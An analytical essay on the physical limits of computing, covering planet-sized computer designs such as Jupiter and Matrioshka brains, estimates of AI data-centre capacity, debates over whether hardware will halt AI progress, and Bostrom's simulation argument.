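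Sandberg sets X at 100,000 watts, which makes the layer 1.6 metres thick for quantum-dot logic at full speed. A sphere with a radius of one kilometre would contain about 20 million cubic metres of computing material, or 0.5 per cent of its volume. The post gives 7.7 million cubic metres and 0.1 per cent, apparently because Sandberg divided by P/X rather than by its cube, as his solution requires. He correctly finds that computing material could fill 86 per cent of the sphere at 3 per cent of full speed.

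Zeus's pipes could carry 100,000 watts per square metre to the surface, over 200 times what the surface can radiate at 300 K, so they do not limit Zeus. But the model leaves out the energy needed for pumping, which was one of Robert Bradbury's objections to solid planets.

In July 1999, several months before Sandberg's paper appeared, Bradbury called Jupiter brains "an obsolete concept". He argued in *M-Brains trump J-Brains* that an object the size of Jupiter would melt if it used all of a star's power, and that a relatively solid one would waste most of its energy pumping coolant.

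He was right that a Jupiter-sized computer using the Sun's entire output would melt. To radiate that much power, it would need a surface temperature of about 18,000 K, three times that of the Sun. But the objection applies only to a planet that uses a whole star's power. Zeus, at 300 K, would use about a billionth of the Sun's output.

The energy needed for pumping depends on the design. Water moving at one metre a second through a smooth pipe a metre wide would lose about 50 million joules per cubic metre to friction on its way from Zeus's centre to its surface. Water warmed by 10 degrees would carry only 42 million joules of heat per cubic metre, so the pumping would produce more heat than the water removed. At a tenth of that speed, the friction loss would equal only about 2 per cent of the heat carried, and Zeus gives off so little heat per square metre that a slow flow would be enough.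 Pumping would take even less energy in the cortex model, because the heat is produced within 1.35 kilometres of the surface.

Bradbury instead proposed the Matrioshka brain, a nest of shells around a star. He would make each layer from the material that computes best at its temperature, with hot, fast layers near the star and cold, slow ones farther out. Most communication would go inward, where the paths are shorter. He estimated that the whole structure would have at least a thousand trillion times humanity's thinking capacity, but conceded that a Jupiter brain might be quicker for a limited set of problems.

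*Reversible computing & MBrains*, an exchange from December 1999, suggests that the computers in each node of such a machine would probably weigh very little compared with their radiators and coolant. It also rejects a design for reversible logic that would run colder than the cosmic background, because of the power refrigeration would need and the delays huge radiators would add.

A computer could process information much faster if it were spread over a larger volume. Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021) describes a cloud of computing material in the wind of a dying giant star, at 150 to 200 K. The cloud would have about the mass of the Earth, less than Zeus's, but a radius of 220 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Its maximum rate is 3 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second, about two trillion times as many as Zeus could erase. But light would take two and a half days to cross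 it, and its builders would have to replace it about every 300 years because the wind would carry it away.

Sandberg replied to Bradbury in August 1999 that a civilization might not want all of its star's power, because computers built from the available matter might need less than the star's full output, especially if people settled for his "cold" Zeus. Bradbury answered that while storing information takes matter, producing new information takes energy, so Sandberg would have to explain why the inhabitants did not want to produce as much as they could.

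Sandberg accepts much of this in his blog post. He concludes that a Jupiter-sized computer would be "tough" to build and an asteroid-sized one far easier. He also concludes that any planet-sized system we find or build will be either reversible or "mostly passive storage rather than processing".

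## How the limits are used in arguments about intelligence

People use the physical limits of computing in three kinds of argument about intelligence. Arguments that computing power cannot grow without end require a physical bound, because a limit on one design does not apply to others. Arguments that physics allows computers far more powerful than the human brain require an estimate for a design that somebody could build, since it may be impossible to build a machine that reaches a physical bound. Calculations of how many minds or simulated worlds a civilization could run require both a design estimate and a figure for the number of operations in a mind.

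### Whether computing power can grow without end

Three years before his paper appeared, Sandberg argued on a mailing list that exponential growth has to end. A civilization that spreads no faster than light can reach a volume of at most (4/3)π(ct)³ in time t. If each region can hold only a finite amount of information, as the Bekenstein bound implies, the civilization's total information can grow no faster than t³ in the long run. Exponential growth would eventually exceed that limit, though he allowed that it could still last a very long time. In *Limits to Value* (2021), Sandberg and Manheim later used the speed of light and thermodynamics to argue that even the amount of value in the universe is finite, a conclusion that requires only a finite bound, however large.

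The dispute sharpened in October 1997, in a thread about constraints on the "singularity", a hypothetical period in which machines smarter than people advance technology ever faster. Ramez Naam, a Microsoft engineer who later wrote science fiction, suggested that known physics should at least put numerical limits on a superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 18 and later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, disagreed. He issued a "Continuing Challenge", which required anyone who wanted to place a physical constraint on a superintelligence to place it on him first.

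He then suggested ways around the limits. Negative matter could cancel the mass of ordinary matter, so a builder could pack any amount of computing material into a given volume. Some physical processes might be impossible for an ordinary computer to simulate, and a machine that exploited them could have infinite power. He claimed that general relativity makes the speed of light arbitrary, so a superintelligence could fill the universe in no time.

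Sandberg replied that the challenge was useful only if the answers relied on known physics or likely extensions of it, since otherwise anyone could win by invoking "unobtainium". He argued that if negative matter existed, empty space would decay into it, because the decay would release energy. Quantum mechanics seems to rule out the infinitely precise numbers that infinite computing would require. Some solutions of Einstein's equations contain shortcuts through space and time, but there is no reason to think that any of these solutions describes our universe.

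Yudkowsky responded by restating the challenge to ask for a practical limit that was "mathematically unbreakable" under known laws, and put the burden of proof on whoever proposed one. His main example was the Tipler cylinder, a spinning cylinder so dense that, according to general relativity, a traveller circling it could return to the past. A computer that could send its results back in time would have no speed limit.

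The example is weaker than it looks, because the physicist Frank Tipler's solution describes an infinitely long cylinder. Sandberg noted in 1999 that some people expected a long finite cylinder to work, but that the equations for it have no exact solution and it would tend to collapse into a ball. Stephen Hawking had also argued in 1992 that making a time machine in a finite region requires negative energy. Yudkowsky had found a solution to the equations, not a way to build the machine. He kept looking for ways around the limits. Yudkowsky (1999), in *TECH*, responded to a news report with "So much for the black-hole limits on Jupiter Brains" and imagined folding many Jupiter brains into tiny pockets of space.

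He was right, though, that a bound is only as reliable as its assumptions. The Bekenstein bound limits how much information a region can hold for a given energy, and Sandberg himself had suggested in 1996 that a region could hold infinite information if its energy grew without limit. He thought this might happen in a Big Crunch, a collapse of the whole universe.

The bound rules out a vertical asymptote, a curve of computing power that reaches infinity on a definite date. Sandberg pointed out that a sphere with a fixed size and energy can store only so much, so anyone who wants to keep the asymptote has to assume infinite energy, infinite space or new physics. But the bound for Zeus alone is about 10⁷⁵ bits, which is so high that it leaves nearly all of Naam's questions unanswered. Naam complained that responding to every limit by saying a smarter being will get round it was no better than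 sticking one's head in the sand.

### Room above the human brain

A computer doesn't have to be the size of a planet to perform more operations than a brain. The largest AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, put the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia at roughly 7 per cent of Colossus 2's. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), from the same research group, estimates that the Huawei site has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Colossus 2 should therefore have the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s.

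ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that the unit counts peak 8-bit operations per second. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* rates one H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second, which gives Colossus 2 a peak of about 2.3 × 10²¹. Bostrom estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, so by his figures the data centre matches between 23,000 and 23 million brains.

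We can't compare this number directly with Zeus's limit of 1.6 × 10³⁸ erasures a second, because a floating-point operation (one addition or multiplication, or FLOP) is not one erasure. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives a rough conversion. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one erases about 8 bits. Intermediate steps erase a few more, and Forethought rounds the total to 10. Operations on more precise numbers would erase more bits, while a reversible circuit could in principle erase none. At 10 erasures per operation, Zeus could do 1.6 × 10³⁷ operations a second at 300 K, about 7 quadrillion times the peak of Colossus 2.

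| Computer | Operations per second | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ | Bostrom's estimates |
| Colossus 2 | 2.3 × 10²¹ | Peak of an existing machine |
| Zeus at 300 K, 10 erasures per operation | 1.6 × 10³⁷ | Physical bound for irreversible logic |
| Planet-mass computer | 10⁴² | Design estimate that Bostrom cites |
| Any computer with Zeus's mass | 6 × 10⁷⁵ | Lloyd's physical bound |

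In what it calls a rough research note, the research organisation Forethought estimates how much of this room for improvement AI could use. It measures progress in "effective compute", in which an algorithm that needs a tenth of the operations counts the same as ten times the hardware. It estimates that better software could multiply effective compute by about 10¹², better chips by 10⁶, and more chips by 10⁵ with energy captured on Earth. Capturing all the Sun's output would add another factor of 10⁹, bringing the combined factor to 10³².

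The estimate for chips has the firmest basis. At room temperature, Landauer's principle allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, enough for 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Forethought puts today's chips at about 10¹³ operations per joule, about three million times below that physical limit. The computing equipment at the Huawei site uses 170 megawatts and performs only about 10¹² operations per joule, even at peak speed. For chips of the present kind, Forethought cites an Epoch estimate of only a 200-fold improvement, which would still leave them far from the limit.

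The software estimate is the largest of the three. Forethought assumes that a human brain performs 10²⁴ operations while learning over a lifetime and, extrapolating from earlier models, that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹. If the two kinds of operation are equally useful, the brain learns 100,000 times more efficiently. Forethought then multiplies this by 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ because people spend little time on focused study and evolution probably didn't find the best possible algorithm. Both reasons are plausible, but no law of physics determines either factor.

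### The case that hardware will stop AI much sooner

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Tim Dettmers (2025) thinks AI will stop improving long before limits like these matter. Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, is known for methods that let large models run on less hardware. He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system that can do everything people can, including physical work.

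He starts from a problem like the wiring problem in Zeus. Arithmetic on a chip takes little time and energy, but moving data takes more of both the farther it has to travel. Larger memories are therefore slower, and extra arithmetic units are useless if memory can't deliver data to them fast enough. He adds that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. For years, improvements in GPUs, the chips that train most AI models, provided that growth. He thinks their performance for the price peaked around 2018, and that manufacturers have since relied on gains they can make only once, such as reducing the precision of numbers from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4. In December 2025 he expected scaling to continue for one or two more years.

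Dan Fu of Together AI replied that month. According to the company's *Research POV* (2025), he pointed out that leading training runs use only about 20 per cent of their chips' peak arithmetic, and that finished models often use less than 10 per cent when running. He also argued that the models of the time had been built on old hardware, so they did not yet show the effect of newer clusters. This is a good answer to the claim that present chips can't deliver any more performance. But full utilisation would speed up training only about fivefold, and if Dettmers is right about memory, we should expect much of the chips' arithmetic capacity to go unused.

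Growth has continued since. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. These figures are evidence against an early end to scaling, but not against Dettmers's point about cost, because companies can also add capacity by spending more.

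The constraints Sandberg describes are already changing how companies build AI clusters. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data*, reports that clusters of more than 100,000 AI chips are outgrowing single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to join sites in different regions. Spreading a cluster across sites provides more power and cooling but lengthens communication delays, the same trade-off as in a Dyson swarm.

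But none of this shows that AGI will never happen. Dettmers describes limits on budgets and on one family of chips, while a physical bound would have to cover every other kind of hardware and algorithm. He tries to extend his argument by claiming that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is close to physically optimal, but he gives no calculation. Chips also remain millions of times less efficient than Landauer's principle allows.

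His comparison with the brain does not support his argument either. He argues that human intelligence has reached a physical limit because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support a larger brain as well as her own. Digestion does not limit a data centre's energy supply. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, which is evidence that human-level intelligence need not take much power.

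### Counting minds

Bostrom needed an estimate of computing power for his simulation argument, which he published in 2003 as *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*. He considers civilizations that become advanced enough to simulate the whole mental history of their ancestors. Let f be the fraction of human-level civilizations that reach this stage and choose to run such simulations, and N the average number that each of them runs. If a simulated history contains as many people as a real one, the fraction of people who are simulated is

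fN / (fN + 1)

When N is very large, this fraction is close to 1 unless f is close to zero. So almost no civilizations reach that stage, or almost none that reach it run the simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated.

To show that N could be enormous, Bostrom estimates how many operations it would take to simulate human history. About 100 billion people have lived for an average of 50 years each, which gives 1.5 × 10²⁰ seconds of experience. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second per brain, the simulation would take 1.5 × 10³⁴ to 1.5 × 10³⁷ operations. Bostrom's paper gives 10³³ to 10³⁶, which is more than ten times too low, but the error makes little difference to his argument, because a planet-mass computer that performs 10⁴² operations a second could complete even 1.5 × 10³⁷ operations in a second with about 0.0015 per cent of its capacity.

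Bostrom's figure of 10⁴² operations a second, now associated with Jupiter brains, comes from Bradbury's manuscript on Matrioshka brains, not from Sandberg. Bradbury called Jupiter brains obsolete, and the figure fits a Matrioshka brain much better. Eric Drexler, whose designs for molecular machinery Bradbury relied on, estimated that mechanical nanocomputers could perform about 10¹⁶ instructions per joule. At that efficiency, 10⁴² operations a second would take 10²⁶ watts, about a quarter of the Sun's output.

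Even with its surface at 3,600 K, a solid sphere the size of Zeus could erase only about 3 × 10⁴¹ bits a second, so it would need partly reversible logic or radiators larger than its own surface. If the radiators ran at 300 K and each operation erased one bit, they would have to enclose a sphere about as big as the Sun.

The correction barely weakens Bostrom's argument. Zeus at 300 K, with ordinary irreversible logic and 10 erasures per operation, could simulate the most computationally demanding history in a little under a second, or about 34 million histories a year. If only one civilization in a million built such a machine and used it for a year, fN would be about 34 and 97 per cent of people would be simulated. Signal delay hardly matters, because separate histories don't have to communicate.

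The result depends far more on how many operations a mind requires. In a 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation (copying a particular brain in software), Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating the electrical behaviour of a brain's neurons in detail would take about 10²² operations a second. At that rate, Zeus would need about 26 hours to simulate one history. If a simulation had to follow individual molecules, they estimated that a single brain would take 10⁴³ operations a second. Zeus couldn't run even one such brain at normal speed, and a full history would take more than 100 million times the age of the universe. Nobody knows which level of detail a mind requires, and Bostrom also has to assume that a simulated brain would be conscious.

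### From computation to intelligence

The number of operations a computer can perform is a poor measure of how well it can think. In chess, for example, a player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking one move further ahead multiplies the work by 35. Under the generous assumption that a computer can examine one position per operation, Colossus 2 could check every possible line of play to a depth of nearly 14 moves in one second, counting each side's moves separately. Zeus at its erasure limit, with 7,000 trillion times the computing power, could look 24 moves ahead in the same time.

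A smaller computer with a better algorithm can outperform a planet-sized one. Alpha-beta pruning, a standard method in chess programs, skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. In the best case, it doubles the search depth for the same number of positions. Colossus 2 could then search more than 27 moves ahead, farther than Zeus could without pruning.

Chess searched in this way is an extreme case, because each extra step multiplies the computation needed by the same factor. Other tasks may benefit much more from extra computation, but we can't use complexity theory to identify them in general. As *10 quick takes about AGI* points out, the theory mostly concerns how the resources needed for exact, fully general solutions grow with the size of a problem, while useful intelligence often needs only an approximate answer to a particular case.

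There must be some limit to how well software can perform on fixed hardware, because a memory of n bits can hold at most 2ⁿ programs and one of them must be the best at any given task. But for a single megabyte, the number of possible programs has more than two million digits. Like the Bekenstein bound, this argument shows that a maximum exists but gives no idea how high it is.

Sandberg's *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (2016) responds to some critics who had argued that AI would need impractical amounts of power, based on estimates of the energy needed to emulate a brain. He replied that these estimates apply to copying a brain and are of little use for predicting the energy needs of AI designed from scratch. Such an AI might work directly with high-level concepts instead of simulating billions of neurons, and its energy use would then depend on how much energy it took to handle those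 concepts. There is reason to expect the two approaches to use similar amounts of energy only if the human way of thinking is the most efficient one or the easiest to build.

### Limits and the pace of progress

A distant limit also doesn't show how fast a civilization will approach it. In the 1997 thread, Sandberg contrasted two curves with the same ceiling. If the pace of development had been constant, he expected an S-shaped curve: a few centuries of fast progress, then millennia of slowing progress, then millions of years of stasis. If progress speeds itself up, as believers in the singularity expect, the curve steepens until it hits the limits of physics and suddenly flattens.

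The standard equation for growth with a ceiling shows why the ceiling makes so little difference early on:

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K)

Here x is computing power, r its natural rate of growth and K the limit. If x is the computing power of Colossus 2 and K is Zeus's erasure limit, x/K is about 10⁻¹⁶, so the limit slows growth by about one part in ten thousand trillion. Even if K were a million times smaller, it would have no noticeable effect. The pace depends almost entirely on r, which we can't learn from the physics of planet-sized computers.

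If the largest data centre kept doubling every seven months, it would reach Zeus's limit in about 31 years, which is a reason to expect the doubling to stop. At the efficiency of the Huawei site, a computer that fast would need about 4 per cent of the Sun's output. The supply of electricity, chips and money would constrain it decades before a planet's heat limit did. Forethought also expects that diminishing returns or regulation could slow AI long before physics does.
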